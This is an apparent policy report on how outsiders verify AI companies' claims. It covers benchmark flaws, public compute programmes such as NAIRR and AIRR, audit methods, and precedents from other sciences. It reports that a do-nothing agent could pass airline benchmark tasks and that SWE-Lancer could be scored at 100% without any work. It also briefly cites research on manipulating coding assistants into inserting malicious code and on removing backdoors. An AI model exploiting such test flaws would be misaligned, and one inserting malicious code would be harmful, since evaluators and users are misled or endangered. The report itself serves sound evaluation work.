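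The team also found a fault in one of its own evaluations through the logs, one that more compute would not have fixed. For the airline test, τ-bench, they used an agent from the test's official code that learns from a few worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on it, they discovered that the examples included actual test questions. They excluded the results from their analysis and, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, removed the agent from the leaderboard in December 2025.

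τ-bench had another flaw. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, developed it at the AI company Sierra and reported that even agents built on leading models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of its tasks. The test compares the airline's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. But some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and in those cases the correct response leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing leaves it unchanged too.

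In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The EvalEval article credits this finding to the leaderboard paper, but it comes from Zhu's team, which included Kapoor. The result is consistent with Sierra's conclusion that agents were unreliable; if anything, they were worse than their scores suggested. A newer version of the test fixes several of its known problems.

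Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent tests, most of which AI companies also use, and found that seven had flaws in how they judged success and seven had flaws in their tasks. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of freelance programming work, without completing any of it. Another test, KernelBench, overstated agents' ability to write correct code for GPUs by 31 percentage points. The researchers found these problems mostly by knowing how software tests fail, and checks such as running an agent that does nothing cost very little.

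Using models through companies' services also caused problems. Kapoor and colleagues found that one company hosting DeepSeek's R1 model had replaced it with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the change were not comparable. Another service could switch between more and less compressed copies of a model from one request to the next. Anthropic limited even its highest tier of ordinary customers to $5,000 of use a month unless they got special approval. A university that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids all these problems.

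### Two scores for the same model

The software around a model can change its score as much as a flaw in the test can. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) reports that the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

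The higher score shows what the model can do with suitable software on a hard test, on which leading models had scored below 1% when it came out in March. The lower score is better for comparing companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A reader who compared that with OpenAI's 100% would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's model did better under equal conditions.

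But a standard setup isn't necessarily fair to every model. In the leaderboard team's web-browsing test, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with another. On two other tests, scaffolds built for the particular test beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons. The best remedy is to publish scores from both the standard and adapted setups and describe each setup, as ARC Prize does in part. To learn why ARC Prize's two scores differ by almost 30 points, an outsider would need the adapted software and enough access to the model to change one feature at a time.

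### What decided each case

The table shows the main resource that let outsiders reach a result, and what still limited them.

| Case | Outsiders' compute | What decided it | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chip placement, first test | 8 GPUs and 26 data-collecting processes | Not settled, because Google could blame the compute and the lack of pre-training | Compute, pre-trained parameters, Google's data |
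| Google's chip placement, updated test | More than 14,000 GPU-hours | Compute and access to the released parameters | Google's data |
| Retraining AlphaFold 2 | About 50,000 GPU-hours | Compute, along with the expertise to write the training code | Compute for a fully independent run |
| AlphaFold 2 and shape-switching proteins | Little beyond an existing retrained model | Data on what the models had seen | DeepMind's own training data |
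| Chinchilla | Almost none | Data recovered from a chart, and statistical expertise | The original results |
| Agents' logs | API use and rented machines | Access to complete logs, and expertise | Money for repeated runs |
| The agent that does nothing | Almost none | Expertise | Nothing important |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Use of OpenAI's model | Access to the model under two setups | A breakdown of why the scores differ |

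Compute was decisive only where outsiders had to train a model. Even then, the chip researchers also needed Google's parameters, and the OpenFold team also had to rebuild the training code. In the other cases, more GPUs would have made little difference.

These cases are well-documented checks that somebody managed to finish, not a random sample, so the number of rows for each resource is weak evidence of how often it matters. Groups that gave up because they couldn't get enough GPUs, or because a company refused them access, would have published nothing, so the table probably understates both obstacles. It also leans towards claims that companies had described in unusual detail, and three of its rows concern tests of agents rather than a single company's published method. None of the cases checked how much compute a company had used to train a model, which was one of the purposes of the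 2020 proposal.

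## How public programmes decide who gets computing time

The San Diego Supercomputer Center provided the machines for the updated test of Google's chip-placement method. In September 2026 it took over day-to-day operations at NAIRR, the US programme that gives researchers computing time. NAIRR and its British counterpart, AIRR, could support more checks of this kind. Both choose projects from written applications, but neither appears to reserve computing time for testing companies' models.

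### NAIRR from plan to operations centre

The task force that Congress created in 2021 delivered its plan for NAIRR in January 2023, but Congress didn't provide the $2.6 billion it called for. In June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) noted that NAIRR was still not fully authorised or funded.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) started with a pilot, which opened in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still running. In its 2026 budget request, NSF described the pilot as a proof of concept for a possible full programme. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent.

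By April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). NSF reports that the pilot had supported over 800 projects by September 2026.

The San Diego centre, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, leads the new operations centre, which will receive $35 million over five years. Its duties include running a single national portal, supporting and training users, and coordinating the organisations that supply the machines (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).

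The centre can't spend any of its $35 million on GPUs for researchers. NSF's call for bids to run the centre, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars it from using the award to buy or operate the hardware that researchers use for their projects, apart from supporting equipment, or to hold competitions for new machines. Even without these rules, $35 million would rent only about 290 H100s for five years at $2.74 per GPU per hour, the price in completed rentals.

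Other budgets have to pay for the machines. The Texas centre is building a national supercomputing facility for all the sciences, with total funding of about $457 million. Antypas expected it to start operating in fiscal year 2027. In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which will expand access to compute. But the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF’s Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of hardware are rising faster than public investment.

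Congress could give NAIRR a permanent legal basis through the CREATE AI Act, which lawmakers first introduced in July 2023. Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced it on 29 April 2026. The House Science Committee approved the House version 29 to 0 on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) describes the bill's aim as helping more researchers "develop and test advanced AI systems." There is no report of a full House vote since then, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

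The House bill would not provide new appropriations either. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* reports that NAIRR would rely on donations from federal agencies and industry. At the same meeting, the committee approved a separate bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, the government centre that compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its rivals. If both bills passed unchanged, CAISI would have an authorised budget, while academics would still depend on donations.

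The act could also help evaluators through "structured access" to AI, which FedScoop reports would be among NAIRR's resources. The term usually means access on terms set by a model's owner. This resembles the API to commercial models that Anderljung and colleagues proposed. In *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, most supporters stress competitiveness and wider access to computing. Only Daniel Colson, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, mentions independent evaluation of models, which he considers essential to national security and public safety.

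### An application to NAIRR

A university group that wanted to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro on sixteen GPUs for three days to measure how often it gives dangerous answers would need 1,152 GPU-hours.

Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* gives the terms of the pilot's standing call, which opened in May 2024. US-based researchers and educators can apply from universities, nonprofits, government bodies, and start-ups or small businesses that have federal grants. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR is therefore probably eligible. Some machines have stricter rules, and applicants for those at federal sites may have to list their team members' citizenships.

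The group then chooses a type of project. NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* lists research projects, start-up projects, teaching resources, "sandboxes" for trying things out, and closer partnerships with particular suppliers. Universities as well as companies can receive start-up projects. Cornell University received one for KnotGym, a virtual environment that tests how well AI systems can tie and untie knots.

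In a three-page proposal, the group explains its goal and timetable, estimates the computing time and storage it needs, describes its experience, and names a preferred machine and an alternative. According to the instructions for the NAIRR Pilot's first call, reviewers consider whether the project fits the call's theme, whether it is feasible and ready to start, whether it needs the resources, and whether the team knows how to use them. The last criterion avoids wasted machine time but favours groups that have used large clusters before.

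The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests. If the chosen machine is too busy, NAIRR moves an approved project to another with room. Our group's 1,152 GPU-hours would be a modest request by the standards of AI training. However, NAIRR does not fund the research itself and expects applicants to have funding already. A group with good questions but no money to pay for grading the answers would first have to find a grant elsewhere.

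Computing time may come from a public body or a company. Antypas reported that, at the end of March 2025, federal agencies were providing resources to 266 projects and industry to 172, with some projects using both. The largest computing awards involved industry and the Department of Energy. Donors can also leave, and Google, which was on Antypas's list of partners in April 2025, was not on the list in *Current Opportunities* about a year later. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were on both lists, and their presence matters to critics who worry about researchers depending on the companies they test.

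It is less clear how long the group would wait. NAIRR reviews applications in monthly batches, due on the 15th. According to Argonne's page, applicants get a decision by the end of the same month, but according to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, they get it by the end of the following month. If DeepSeek released a model on 16 March and the group applied that day, it would miss the March deadline and join the April batch. It would get its answer by 30 April under the first timetable or by 31 May under the second, so it could wait six to eleven weeks to run a test that takes three days. Antypas listed faster and more interactive access to compute among the possible lessons of the pilot's first year.

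The first call also set conditions that would cause trouble for some evaluators. NAIRR publishes each project's title, abstract and leader's name, so a company could learn that a test was coming. Staff from several participating sites read the proposals, and applicants had to leave out confidential information. All results had to be open and publishable, so a group that tested dangerous capabilities would need an exception.

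### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK government put £250 million into the first stage of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which pays for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) puts the commitment to these two machines at over £350 million by 2030. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn has 1,024 from Intel. The government plans to spend more than £1 billion in all to make AIRR twenty times its 2025 size by 2030.

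Unlike NAIRR, AIRR has fixed limits for each type of award. The table's last column compares these limits with checks described earlier, treating all GPUs as equal.

| Route | Intended users | Limit | What the maximum would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users from universities or industry | 10,000 GPU-hours in three months | DeepSeek-V4-Pro on sixteen GPUs for 26 days |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | 20,000 GPU-hours in three months | The same model for 52 days |
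| Innovator | Larger research partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours in six months | Retraining AlphaFold 2 three times |

Gateway explicitly covers testing and benchmarking algorithms, and its limit is generous for a group querying an open-weight model. Some other checks don't fit the routes well. The updated test of Google's chip-placement method used about 14,000 GPU-hours in its main runs, which is too much for Gateway and far too little for Innovator. Rapid Access would be large enough, but it is meant for businesses. Replicating DeepSeek-V3's training run would take nearly nineteen of the largest Innovator awards.

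All projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. An evaluation of an American or Chinese chatbot that millions of British people use should qualify, though a reviewer looking for economic growth might rank it below a new medical product.

In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of AIRR's first stage by London Economics, a consultancy. By Salmon's account, it is very favourable. It calls the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable." Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The great majority of users who answered a survey said the benefits outweighed the time and resources spent getting access, and about two fifths of users said the programme had led to new innovations, products or services. Unsuccessful applicants and people who never applied might have been less positive about the effort involved.

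AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period London Economics studied. But London Economics warns that this is starting to change, partly because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, now gives start-ups time on the machines. If start-ups and universities compete for the same GPUs, evaluators could lose out to projects that promise jobs or sales, since a successful evaluation may only reveal a product's flaws.

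The planned expansion may not relieve the pressure for long. Technopolis, another consultancy, predicts that British demand for AI compute will grow about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion. The direction of the forecast is plausible, more so than its absolute numbers, which are hard to believe. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours a year, but AIRR's two machines could supply only about 57 million even if every chip ran all the time.

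The EU's system is broadly similar. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating countries. Researchers and companies apply for time on them through calls for proposals, some of which are for AI projects.

### How much goes to testing companies' models

Nobody seems to have published a figure for either NAIRR or AIRR. The projects NSF has chosen to publicise show that some of NAIRR's compute goes to studying AI systems. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five. In one, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could subtly manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. Another, KnotGym, showed that AI systems untie simple knots well but do worse as the knots become more complex.

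NAIRR also supported Hubble, an open-source tool from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for studying why language models memorise their training data. Antypas's slides list two more projects, one on removing backdoors from models and one on how compression affects language models' accuracy and robustness. All of these projects could help someone test a commercial model, but none of the descriptions mentions a particular company's claim.

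*Current Opportunities* features twelve other projects, on subjects such as farm robots, solar weather, nuclear power and the water cycle. Judging by their titles, none appears to test a company's model. Agencies choose such examples for publicity, so they can't be used to estimate what percentage of all projects do this kind of testing.

Someone could properly count evaluation projects from NAIRR's published abstracts by recording whether each project ran a company's model and whether the purpose was to test that model or to use it for something else. They would also need each project's GPU-hours, because a count of projects alone could mislead. One training project that used 150,000 GPU-hours would use as much compute as 130 three-day tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The operations centre could make this work unnecessary by adding a question about evaluation to the application form and publishing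 the totals each year.

### Peer review, reserved time and lotteries

Public programmes could allocate compute for evaluation in several ways. The table compares the main ones.

| Rule | Speed | Fairness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Weeks or months | Favours experienced groups | Depends on who reviews |
| Reserved share | Fast if the programme approves evaluators in advance | Protects evaluators from competition with other fields | Depends on who decides what counts as evaluation |
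| Rapid awards after a model's release | Days | Favours groups with tests ready | Good if approval covers any company's model |
| Lottery | Fast after a basic check | Gives each eligible application the same chance | Strong, because nobody chooses the winners |
| Shared service hosting a model | Almost immediate | Easy for small universities to use | Good for open-weight models, though the operator can see the work |

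Peer review makes the most sense for large replications, where a poor plan wastes a lot of machine time. A reviewer might have warned the San Diego team not to skip pre-training in its first test of Google's chip-placement method. But an eleven-week review is out of proportion to a three-day test, and the delay may mean the test's results come too late to affect how people use the model.

NAIRR's first call gave priority to evaluation but reserved no share of computing time for it. Its list of research aims began with "Testing, evaluating, verifying, and validating AI systems". Four months later, the standing call listed thirteen focus areas, and only one covered the safety, reliability, security and privacy of AI. A fixed share of computing time would be harder to weaken than a theme, which officials can rewrite with each call.

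The share reserved for evaluators could be small. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year, and 2% of that would be about 950,000. That would be enough to retrain AlphaFold 2 nineteen times or run more than 800 three-day tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only a third of what a training run like DeepSeek-V3's would need. The programme could let other researchers use the reserved GPUs when evaluators didn't need them, provided their jobs stopped when a new model came out. Deciding what counts as evaluation would be the hard part, because a group developing its own model also has to test it and would have a reason to describe the whole project as testing.

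For rapid awards, the programme would review the evaluators before it knew which model they would test. A group would submit its methods, security arrangements and maximum use of compute once a year. When a company released a model, the group would notify the operator and start within a day or two. Observatories have similar arrangements for sudden events. Approval should cover any model that fits the method, because officials who had to approve each target could quietly protect a favoured company. Groups that have never evaluated a model would find it hard to win approval, so the programme might reserve a few places for them.

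A lottery would almost entirely remove reviewers' preferences from the decision. The programme would check that each proposal was feasible and safe, then draw from those that passed. If all of the roughly 600 requests to NAIRR by April 2025 had been eligible and of equal size, a draw for 350 awards would have given each a 58% chance. That might be fair, but an evaluator with a 58% chance of getting computing time can't promise to test the next important model. Universities could also improve their odds by submitting more applications, unless the rules limited entries. Lotteries seem best suited to small, exploratory projects that reviewers would struggle to rank.

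### One copy of a model for many users

A public programme can avoid much of this rationing for open-weight models by loading a model once and letting many researchers use it. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, does this using NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois. Antypas describes the Fabric's purpose as letting scientists "probe and alter internals of trillion-parameter AI models."

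In such a service, the researcher writes a short program that specifies the text the model should process and the parts of the model to read or change. The server runs the program on its hosted copy of the model and returns only the requested results. Changes made for one request don't alter the stored parameters, so another researcher can use the same copy. Researchers therefore get access to the model's internals without needing a machine large enough to hold it.

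Sharing one running copy of a model can save a lot of compute. If fifty groups each reserved sixteen GPUs for three days, they would tie up 57,600 GPU-hours, even if each group needed only ten hours of running time. One shared copy on the same number of GPUs would use 11,520 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. The fifty groups would need 500 of its 720 hours, so they could all finish within the month using a fifth of the compute. The operator could also process short requests from several users together.

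The saving from sharing a model disappears when groups want to retrain it, since each needs its own altered copy for a long time. A shared service can also get crowded in the week after a model's release. The operator could limit each group's daily GPU-hours, which would be fairer than letting the first group run a month-long search while the others waited.

A university-run service would protect evaluators from the model's owner about as well as having their own copy of the model would, but a university can only host models whose parameters it has. For closed models, the owner would have to run the server, as Casper and colleagues proposed.

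Shared hosting probably offers the best value for ordinary tests of popular open-weight models. Programmes would still need to make rapid awards to groups that retrain models or test new ones the service hasn't loaded yet, and to peer-review the few projects that need tens of thousands of GPU-hours.

### Checking that researchers use compute as promised

NAIRR's first call required researchers to submit a short update after one month, another after three, and a three-page final report, all based on their own accounts of their work. A public cluster's operators can check much of this because the job scheduler logs which account used which GPUs and for how long.

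The operator can't tell how a group is using its award from total GPU-hours alone. Our group's award of 1,152 GPU-hours would cover 16 GPUs for 72 hours, as planned, but also 64 GPUs for 18 hours. The second pattern might mean the group was training a model instead of querying one. It might also have a good explanation, such as a test that involves retraining, so the operator should ask before suspending anyone. Tiers like those Heim and Anderljung proposed would keep the paperwork proportionate.

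The operator could check that the group tested the right model by calculating a cryptographic hash of the parameter files, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in them. If the hash matches that of the developer's official release, the group started with an unaltered copy. Groups often compress a model to fit their hardware, which also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. They should report any compression.

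The same technique can show that researchers didn't change a test after seeing the results. Before the first run, the group calculates a hash of its questions and scoring rules and gives it to the programme. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, so the company can't train its model on them. When the group publishes its results, it also releases the questions, or shows them to an auditor in confidence if they are dangerous. Anyone with the files can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches. A group could still register several versions of a test and publish only the most striking one, so the final report should list every version and every completed run.

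A programme could also release compute in instalments, for example a third at the start and the rest after the one-month update. That would limit the compute wasted if a project went wrong. It would suit a three-day test poorly, because the test would be over before the first update.

When a programme rents machines, the cloud company holds the logs. If the company also owns the model under test, it could use them to learn when the testers were working and how much compute they used. The programme's contract should therefore give the logs to the public operator and bar the company from using them for anything except billing and security. The operator's access should also be limited, because an agency that can inspect every question could put pressure on researchers whose findings it dislikes. For most checks, the operator needs only the job records and the hashes.

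A programme can use these records to check that a group spent its GPU-hours on the promised model and test, but not to judge whether the test was any good. Other researchers have to judge that from the published questions and answers. When deciding on renewals, a programme should withdraw the remaining hours from a group that never ran its test, but not from one that ran it properly and found nothing wrong with the model.

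## Shared facilities and independent checks in other sciences

The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which supplied the machines for the retest of Google's chip-placement method, began in the 1980s under an earlier American programme to give academics computing power. Scientists also share telescopes and X-ray sources that no single university could afford. They have set up separate bodies to settle disputes in which companies or regulators have a lot at stake. Under the 2020 proposal, public compute would serve both purposes. In other sciences, the shared facilities gave researchers machines, and the bodies that settled disputes got them access to someone else's data.

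### The US supercomputer centres

American universities fell behind in computing during the 1970s. NSF ended its programme for campus computing in 1972, and at about the same time IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts. *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) found that only two universities had supercomputers, and that most other supercomputers were in government laboratories and industry. According to NCSA, the centre later founded at the University of Illinois, the astrophysicist Larry Smarr had to run his calculations at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, or travel to Germany.

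Lax's panel argued that individual research grants could not reliably pay for supercomputers, because computing had to compete with salaries in each grant's budget. It also found that some existing machines were underused even though scientists were pressing for access to supercomputers. Academics had little money to rent commercial time and poor network connections to the machines. The panel recommended better access, training, software research and the development of faster computers. It left the question of how to fund the facilities and allocate time on them for later study.

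NSF began by buying scientists time on commercial supercomputers, for which it asked Congress for $6 million in 1983 (Los Angeles Times, 1985). *Report of the Task Force* (1995), a review of NSF's programme, says this first phase provided more than 5,000 hours to over 200 projects at 80 institutions. For 1985 Congress gave the programme $41.46 million, about twice what NSF had requested. NSF established four centres that year and a fifth in 1986. Academics therefore got machines of their own about three years after the panel's report.

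Computer makers helped pay for the centres with discounts, equipment, software and staff worth between 34% and 57% of NSF's contribution, depending on the year. The task force saw no obvious harm in this, partly because each centre dealt with different suppliers and none had an exclusive arrangement. But the researchers mostly studied things like galaxies and proteins, so they had little reason to publish anything that would upset a supplier. A group that tests Google's model on Google's cloud might have reason to publish findings that upset Google.

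Relying on one supplier contributed to the closure of the John von Neumann Center, which had planned to use a new computer from a company called ETA. When ETA failed, NSF reviewed the centre, found major problems and did not renew its funding.

Committees of experts allocated the computer time. Most applicants already had a grant for the research itself, so the committees mainly considered their computing methods and how much time they needed. Scientists still had to succeed in two competitions, one for research funding and one for computer time, as NAIRR applicants often do today. Researchers asked for at least twice as much time as the centres had. About 8% of users got about 80% of the computer time. The task force approved of this because it thought the centres should concentrate on problems that smaller machines couldn't handle. That priority would have put an evaluator with a hundred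 small tests to run at a disadvantage.

The task force also considered vouchers, nicknamed "green stamps", which researchers could spend at the centre of their choice. It worried that if the vouchers eventually became cash, researchers would spend it on their own immediate needs and nobody could finance a large shared machine. The cloud credits that Brundage and colleagues suggested carry a similar risk for anyone who wants to repeat a training run.

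The centres achieved much of what their founders wanted. Researchers used them to make advances in cosmology and materials science, and staff at the Illinois centre wrote Mosaic, a web browser that greatly increased interest in the internet. NSF then replaced the four remaining centres with two partnerships and phased out its funding for the programme's centres at Cornell and Pittsburgh (NSF 1997). More than forty years after Lax's report, a *Retrospective on the Lax Report* still finds gaps in the workforce and in the upkeep of scientific software. Public compute for AI could easily have the same problems.

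Access to supercomputers didn't give academics access to companies' data. Lax's panel noted that engineers had used supercomputers to design the wings of the Boeing 767. An academic with time at one of the new centres could simulate airflow over a wing, but couldn't check Boeing's calculations without Boeing's design.

### Observing time on Hubble

NASA and the European Space Agency built the Hubble Space Telescope, and the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore manages its scientific work. Astronomers from any country can apply to use it. STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34* (2025) offered up to 2,700 orbits of observing time. *HST Cycle 34* (Hamanowicz, 2026) reports that astronomers requested 20,487 orbits, about 7.5 times as many. *Hubble Cycle 33 Science Highlights* (Reid, Watkins and López-Morales, 2025) reports that 282 reviewers considered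 800 proposals in the previous round, of which 151 (19%) succeeded.

The deadline for the latest round was 16 April 2026. Review panels met in late June, and STScI planned to announce the results by late July. The observations run from November 2026 to October 2027. After the deadline, an astronomer waits about three months for a decision and six to eighteen months for the data. Anyone who has an idea after the deadline normally has to wait for the next round.

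Astronomers can also get telescope time through faster routes. STScI's *HST Proposal Categories* explains that they can ask at any time of year for compelling observations that nobody could have anticipated. They can also get approval to observe a type of event, such as an exploding star, before knowing when or where one will occur. In the latest round they asked for 29 such observations that would disrupt the telescope's schedule. Rapid awards to AI evaluators would work much the same way.

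STScI also divides the available orbits between proposals of different sizes, aiming for similar success rates. Half of the 2,700 orbits are for programmes of up to 34 orbits each, and the rest are split equally between medium and large programmes. An AI compute programme that did this could support an occasional large replication without displacing dozens of small tests.

The telescope's calibration programme is less encouraging. STScI does the most important calibration itself but invites outsiders to propose work that fills the gaps. The proposed work must check how accurately the instruments measure and be useful to other astronomers. Hamanowicz counted no such proposals in the latest round. Astronomers have used the telescope for decades, so there may be little left to calibrate, but it may also be that few of them want to use a scarce chance to observe on checking the equipment. Academics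 have a similar reason to avoid confirming an AI company's figures.

Winning time on Hubble, like winning time through NAIRR, doesn't guarantee money to analyse the results. STScI gives grants to successful US researchers only if NASA has the funds, and NASA (2025) warned that it expected funding for the latest round to be lower than usual.

### Hiding applicants' names

For years, men were more likely than women to win time on Hubble. *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) examined 15,545 applications from 16 rounds and found that reviewers accepted 23% of those led by men and 19% of those led by women. The Space Telescope Science Institute responded by hiding applicants' identities in stages. It removed the leader's name from the front page, then replaced first names with initials, and later listed team members alphabetically so that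 the leader didn't stand out. In 2018 it removed names completely and told applicants to write without revealing who they were.

Johnson and Kirk found that the gap between men and women fell from about five percentage points before the changes to about two afterwards. But only one of the five later rounds was fully anonymous, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of full anonymity. It also wasn't a controlled experiment, and other things may have changed over the same years. *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021) quotes Neill Reid of STScI as saying that "nothing changed" after the early measures, which suggests that partly hiding names may not be enough.

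In the first fully anonymous round, women had a slightly higher success rate than men (8.7% versus 8.0%). *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men did better again in the next three rounds, but that the outcomes were probably fairer than they would have been with names. Berkowitz puts the remaining gap at about one percentage point.

Newcomers benefited more clearly. About 5% of the winning Hubble proposals in the previous decade came from people who had never led a successful one, compared with 30% in the first three fully anonymous rounds.

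Experience may still affect how much time applicants receive when their names are hidden. The James Webb Space Telescope also uses anonymous review. In *An update to 'Allocating time on scientific platforms in outer space'*, Williams (2026) analysed 1,208 of its programmes from five rounds and found no overall link between a leader's gender and the amount of time awarded. Leaders who had won Webb time before received about 19% more than others, after allowing for differences such as team size. However, the analysis covers only successful proposals, and experienced astronomers may ask for more time.

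The evidence closest to public compute comes from Australia. Kingsley, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the cross-disciplinary utility of anonymizing applications for scientific equipment*, studied applications to four organisations that run national facilities. The facilities included supercomputers in Canberra and Perth, according to Times Higher Education. Early-career researchers had more success once applicants' names were hidden. Men and women had been about equally successful before the change, and mostly remained so.

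Hiding applicants' names could also help a group whose earlier tests had embarrassed an AI company, because a reviewer with ties to the company wouldn't know who was applying, though in a small field the reviewer might guess. The programme would still have to check that the group could do the work safely. Hubble's reviewers judge the science first and then read a separate document about the team's expertise. An AI programme could do its security checks at that second stage.

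### Free beam time for published research

Synchrotrons are particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays, used to study the structure of materials and proteins. In the United States, the Department of Energy pays for most of the large ones. Panels of scientists rank proposals to use them, typically two or three times a year, and some facilities have quicker routes for short experiments. Researchers have used synchrotrons to determine the detailed structures of many proteins and of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. The ribosome research won the 2009 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

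Researchers can usually use a US synchrotron for free if they intend to publish their results, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. Public compute could follow the same rule, so that an AI company couldn't use subsidised machines to test its own product privately. The rule doesn't ensure that researchers publish boring or inconclusive results, so an AI programme would still need final reports like NAIRR's.

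Academics can also use synchrotrons to study commercial products. They can buy a battery, X-ray it and publish the results without asking the manufacturer. They can examine an open-weight model in a similar way, but more compute wouldn't help them see inside a closed model, because its developer doesn't release the weights.

### The Six Cities re-analysis

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that people in more polluted American cities died earlier. They had followed about 8,100 adults in six cities for 14 to 16 years. After they allowed for smoking and other differences, the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the least polluted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress wanted the data, but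 Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent re-analysis instead. The institute is a nonprofit that gets roughly equal core funding from the EPA and the motor industry, and it takes no position on what regulations should be. It appointed an expert panel to oversee the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to carry it out.

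Krewski's team first compared a sample of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the Harvard calculations. They found a programming error that had cut short the follow-up of some participants, but correcting it barely changed the result. They then tried different statistical models and looked for other explanations, such as exposure to pollution at work. The link between fine particles and early death remained, although it was stronger among people with less education. The team also re-analysed a much larger study that used American Cancer Society data. They confirmed its main finding, but concluded that sulphur dioxide might account for part of the effect.

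Both sides largely accepted the re-analysis because each had helped to fund the institute and neither controlled the analysts. Krewski's team had not worked on the original study and could see the confidential data. The parties had also accepted the arrangement before anyone knew the result, which made the result harder to dismiss.

The re-analysis came out in July 2000, three years after the EPA had set its limits, and it didn't end the political dispute. Some critics still wanted the raw data, which a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed in 2013.

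### Yale's access to companies' clinical trials

The Yale Open Data Access project lets outsiders re-analyse companies' clinical trials. Its first case was Infuse, a Medtronic product that encourages bone growth after spinal surgery. Some surgeons had accused company-funded researchers of understating its harms. In 2011 Medtronic agreed to give Yale about $2.5 million and its data on individual patients. Yale selected teams at Oregon Health & Science University and the University of York to analyse the same data separately.

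The two teams published their results in June 2013, almost two years later. Neither found that Infuse had a clinically meaningful advantage in pain relief over a graft of the patient's own bone. The Oregon team also concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms. Medtronic had paid for the work, but it couldn't stop either team from publishing.

Johnson & Johnson joined the project in 2014. The company pays for the service, and Yale decides who can use the data. Researchers submit a plan to Yale. If Yale approves it, they sign an agreement and analyse the records on a secure server without downloading them. The process usually takes weeks or months. The project has handled several hundred requests, but these have led to far fewer published papers, partly because such studies can take years.

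Few researchers use such access to check a company's original claim. In 2016 Ann Marie Navar and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on three data-sharing platforms, including Yale's. Researchers had requested data from only about 15% of the available trials, and most wanted to answer new questions rather than confirm the published results. Those new studies are useful, but the pattern weakens the assumption that academics will check companies' claims if given the means. In the Infuse case, by contrast, Yale commissioned the two teams specifically to check the evidence.

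### Which features carry over

A shared cluster for open-weight models could work much like a telescope or a synchrotron, because researchers would already have the parameters they wanted to study. Evaluators of closed models need something closer to what Krewski's team had, which was access to confidential material on terms its owner accepted. The Six Cities and Infuse re-analyses did not need a supercomputer.

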